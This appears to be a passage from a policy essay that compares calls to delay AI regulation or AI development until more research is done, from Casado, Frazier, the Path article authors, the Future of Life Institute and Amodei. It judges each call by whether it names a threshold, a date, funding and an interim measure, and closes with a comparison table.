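Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was one of the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, quotes him admitting that a venture capitalist "clearly" has a bias and should not drive the debate, as he had done over the bill. He objected mainly to one part of the bill's design, developer liability, which he saw as a break with decades of software policy. Research on the dangers of AI might show that the break was worthwhile, but changing the bill could also have answered his objection.

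Casado's broader argument in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) does depend on research, because he wants governments to keep current rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. Those rules provide a clear interim measure, since laws against fraud and hacking still apply to people who use AI. He also identifies a question to research, but he doesn't give a date, a budget or a plan for giving researchers access to companies' models.

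Casado doesn't say what level of marginal risk would be enough, and his definition makes this harder to guess. Most researchers use the term for any added risk, but he uses it for a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. His example is the first internet worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. If AI made ordinary hacking ten times as common, it would create a large marginal risk on the usual definition but might create none on Casado's.

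He also applies a lower standard to claims of safety. He calls for thorough research on risk, but writes that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Those examples are very weak evidence about whether a general-purpose model helps someone make a weapon. His strongest evidence is that some people considered OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect. That is a good reason to distrust some early warnings, but it doesn't show that later models are safe.

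Casado has also named no threshold for sufficient evidence, so nobody can tell whether his standard has changed or whether the evidence now meets it. After his essay, attackers used AI to automate most of an intrusion, which might count as a new class of risk. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, his firm, a16z, still asks for new laws to be evidence-based and to define marginal risks clearly. Casado could resolve this by naming a threshold, such as a trial in which AI doubles novices' success at a laboratory task, and stating which rule he would then accept.

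### Frazier's research before regulation

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, the law professor Frazier (2024) argues that research should take priority over regulation while AI is young. He proposes an international body that would study the risks and turn its findings into recommendations, which governments could use to write rules and fund the next round of studies.

Frazier says the researchers would need data, computing power and expertise, and governments would have to pool money to provide them. He says the researchers would also need secure funding, and points out that the IPCC lost nearly half its annual operating budget when the United States withdrew its support in 2017. The paper discloses that Meta helped fund the series in which it appeared, and says the funders had no editorial role.

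Frazier does not set a deadline for the first rules, but he wants reports on AI to come much faster than the IPCC's assessments, which take six or seven years each. His proposal would be stronger if he listed the findings that should lead to a rule, because even annual reports can continue for decades without changing anything.

Frazier's main example also weakens the case for putting research first. Crash tests improved car safety because engineers had accident reports to learn from, and regulators updated the reporting requirements as they learned more. Frazier notes that this began only after the dangers of cars were obvious. He would have preferred research before the first mass-produced cars, but much of the evidence came from people driving them, and some came from the reports that regulators required.

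Governments have since created something close to what Frazier asked for. The *International AI Safety Report* and the United Nations panel both collect expert views from many countries, although neither has the pooled computing power he wanted. By his own reasoning, governments should now be turning the findings of both into policy. Someone who cites Frazier to argue for another round of research before any rule would be requiring more research than he did.

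### The Path article and its sequel

Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics published a short article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. It argues that "highly committal" policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Dawn Song, one of the authors, told Brice that legislators had considered about 120 federal AI proposals and 600 state ones in the past year. She thought many were rushed and ignored unforeseen consequences.

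The article raises questions about many risks, from scams to extreme ones, and recommends studying how much AI adds to each. It also suggests registering capable models, testing them before release and reporting incidents afterwards. Its best idea is a blueprint that would set out in advance which policy response would follow each possible finding, much like if-then commitments.

But the authors left the blueprint to be written later, as the last of four milestones, after a list of risks, research on marginal risk and a list of possible policies. They gave no dates for any of them. Casper and colleagues object that the milestones are too vague for anyone to tell when they have been reached, and argue that an existing database of AI risks already met the first one. The interim measure is also unclear, because the article recommends transparency but says that even which developers to cover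 needs further study.

Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had industry ties they did not disclose in the article. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024, the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the affiliations.

One of the five was Li, who had founded World Labs. Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024) reports that Andreessen Horowitz jointly led the company's first funding round. Casado and Wang's *What's In a World?* (2024) announced the firm's investment 11 days before the article came out. When Casado later wrote that top AI academics had already proposed his approach, readers would have wanted to know that his firm had invested in the company of one of the approach's prominent supporters.

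These ties should have been disclosed, but the omission does not make the argument wrong. Li also co-led the expert group that advised Newsom after the veto. Its report called for more disclosure and outside checks, so her advice did not simply protect AI companies from new rules.

In July 2025, all 17 authors and three new ones published a longer article in the journal *Science*. This time they listed many of their industry ties, including Li's to World Labs. They acknowledged that companies had used calls for evidence to justify inaction on tobacco and climate change, and wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited.

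They also made the interim measure much clearer. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large companies to disclose more about safety, and monitor harm after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, because companies' terms of service can forbid the methods those researchers need. They still left the link between particular findings and particular policies to future work, though they had called for that link in the first of their two articles.

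### Calls to hold back development

The best-known call to hold back AI development is an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not pause quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent audits.

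The letter specifies an interim measure, a task for the researchers and a minimum period, and it calls for public funding of safety research. Elon Musk, one of its most prominent signatories, had set up a rival AI company the same month, and a pause could have helped it catch up. As with Casado, this was a reason to check the argument but did not refute it.

The main problem was that the signatories wanted protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and nobody knew how to achieve that in six months. The standard is also oddly lax for a catastrophe. If it means 95% certainty, the D.C. Circuit's rough figure for criminal trials, it would allow a 5% chance of disaster. The signatories could have set a smaller goal, such as an agreed set of tests for dangerous abilities, and stated whether the pause would end if the experts failed to meet it.

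In October 2025, the same institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably.

The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has much the same weakness as Casado's essay. Casado wants no new rules until people understand the marginal risk, and the signatories want no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither gives a date or says how anyone would measure success. A few critics could prolong the ban by denying that a consensus existed, just as a few could prolong the wait for rules. The statement also includes no plan to fund the research that might produce the consensus.

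The two positions still differ in merit. If superintelligence could cause irreversible harm, that is a reason to place the burden of proof on its developers. But the signatories should then explain why a long ban would do less harm. They could also define consensus, for example as agreement among 80% of an independent panel, and list the tests they expect the panel to use.

The later statement sets a stricter condition for ending the restriction than the 2023 letter did, but it covers a narrower kind of AI and would allow developers to build systems far more powerful than GPT-4. The institute has therefore not simply asked for more each time.

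In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories might lose money if their companies slowed down, so their support is more informative than support from a rival with something to gain. But they may also expect an international arrangement to keep their employers from falling behind competitors.

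Calling for tools to verify a slowdown requires less evidence than calling for a pause, because governments can develop the tools without deciding to slow down. Developing them would leave that decision open, so governments would also need to agree on which findings should lead them to use the tools and who would decide whether those findings had appeared.

### Amodei's short delays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more detailed proposals in November 2026. He wants laws that require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside tests and allow evaluators to work inside their companies. Under his proposals, governments could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

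He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

These proposals do well on dates, access and interim measures. The limits on releases end when the filters have improved, so they depend on a result. A delay set only by date is harder to justify as research, because it would end in January whether or not security had improved. To judge such a delay, outsiders would need a measure of security or alignment chosen in advance, and would need to know what result would make Anthropic wait longer.

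David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Anthropic could benefit if smaller rivals found outside tests and resident evaluators harder to afford. Legislators can check this by looking at which companies a bill covers and what it would cost each of them. If the duties apply only to the few companies with the most powerful models, the charge is weaker. Sacks's own background is a reason to check whether his argument serves his interests too.

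Another criticism is that Anthropic's delay is too small to matter. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of six weeks. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a serious security problem. But it gives the rest of the world almost no extra time to study the risks, so it isn't a substitute for the rules Amodei wants.

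### The calls side by side

The table leaves out *Pacing the Frontier* because its signatories asked for tools rather than a delay. The last column gives a suggestion for the most useful addition to each of the other calls.

| Call | What would end the wait | Date | Money and access | Interim measure | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, 2024 | An analysis of where AI is heading | None | Names studies already under way | Narrower laws and voluntary commitments | The finding that would lead him to sign |
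| Casado, 2024 | Understanding marginal risk | None | None | Existing law | A threshold for marginal risk |
| Frazier, 2024 | Advice from an international body | Reports faster than the IPCC's | Pooled money, data and computing power | Existing rules | Findings that should lead to a rule |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 | A blueprint not yet written | None | More funding and transparency, no amounts | Unclear | Dates for the milestones |
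| *Science* article, 2025 | Left to future work | None | Company disclosures, protection for researchers | Testing, disclosure and monitoring | The blueprint itself |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Protocols that make AI safe beyond reasonable doubt | At least six months | Public funding and independent audits | No training beyond GPT-4 | An achievable goal |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus and public support | None | None | A ban | A way to measure consensus |
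| Amodei, 2026 | Better filters for releases, mostly dates for the rest | January for training, perhaps 60–90 days between models | Outside tests and resident evaluators | Short delays, no general pause | A firm length for the proposed wait |

Every call for research includes a question, but most of the questions are too broad for one study to answer. People on both sides also leave out details. Casado and the superintelligence signatories leave out the most, though they want opposite things. Only the pause letter and Amodei's proposals set a definite waiting period.

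The number of gaps doesn't measure how good a policy is. A ban on superintelligence could be right even though its supporters described the conditions for lifting it badly, and Amodei's precise delays could still be too short. Legislators can ask about the gaps at a hearing. They could ask Casado which trial result would persuade him to support a rule, and ask a supporter of the ban which result would persuade them to lift it. If either says that no result would, legislators should debate that person's position as a policy rather than treat it as a request for research.
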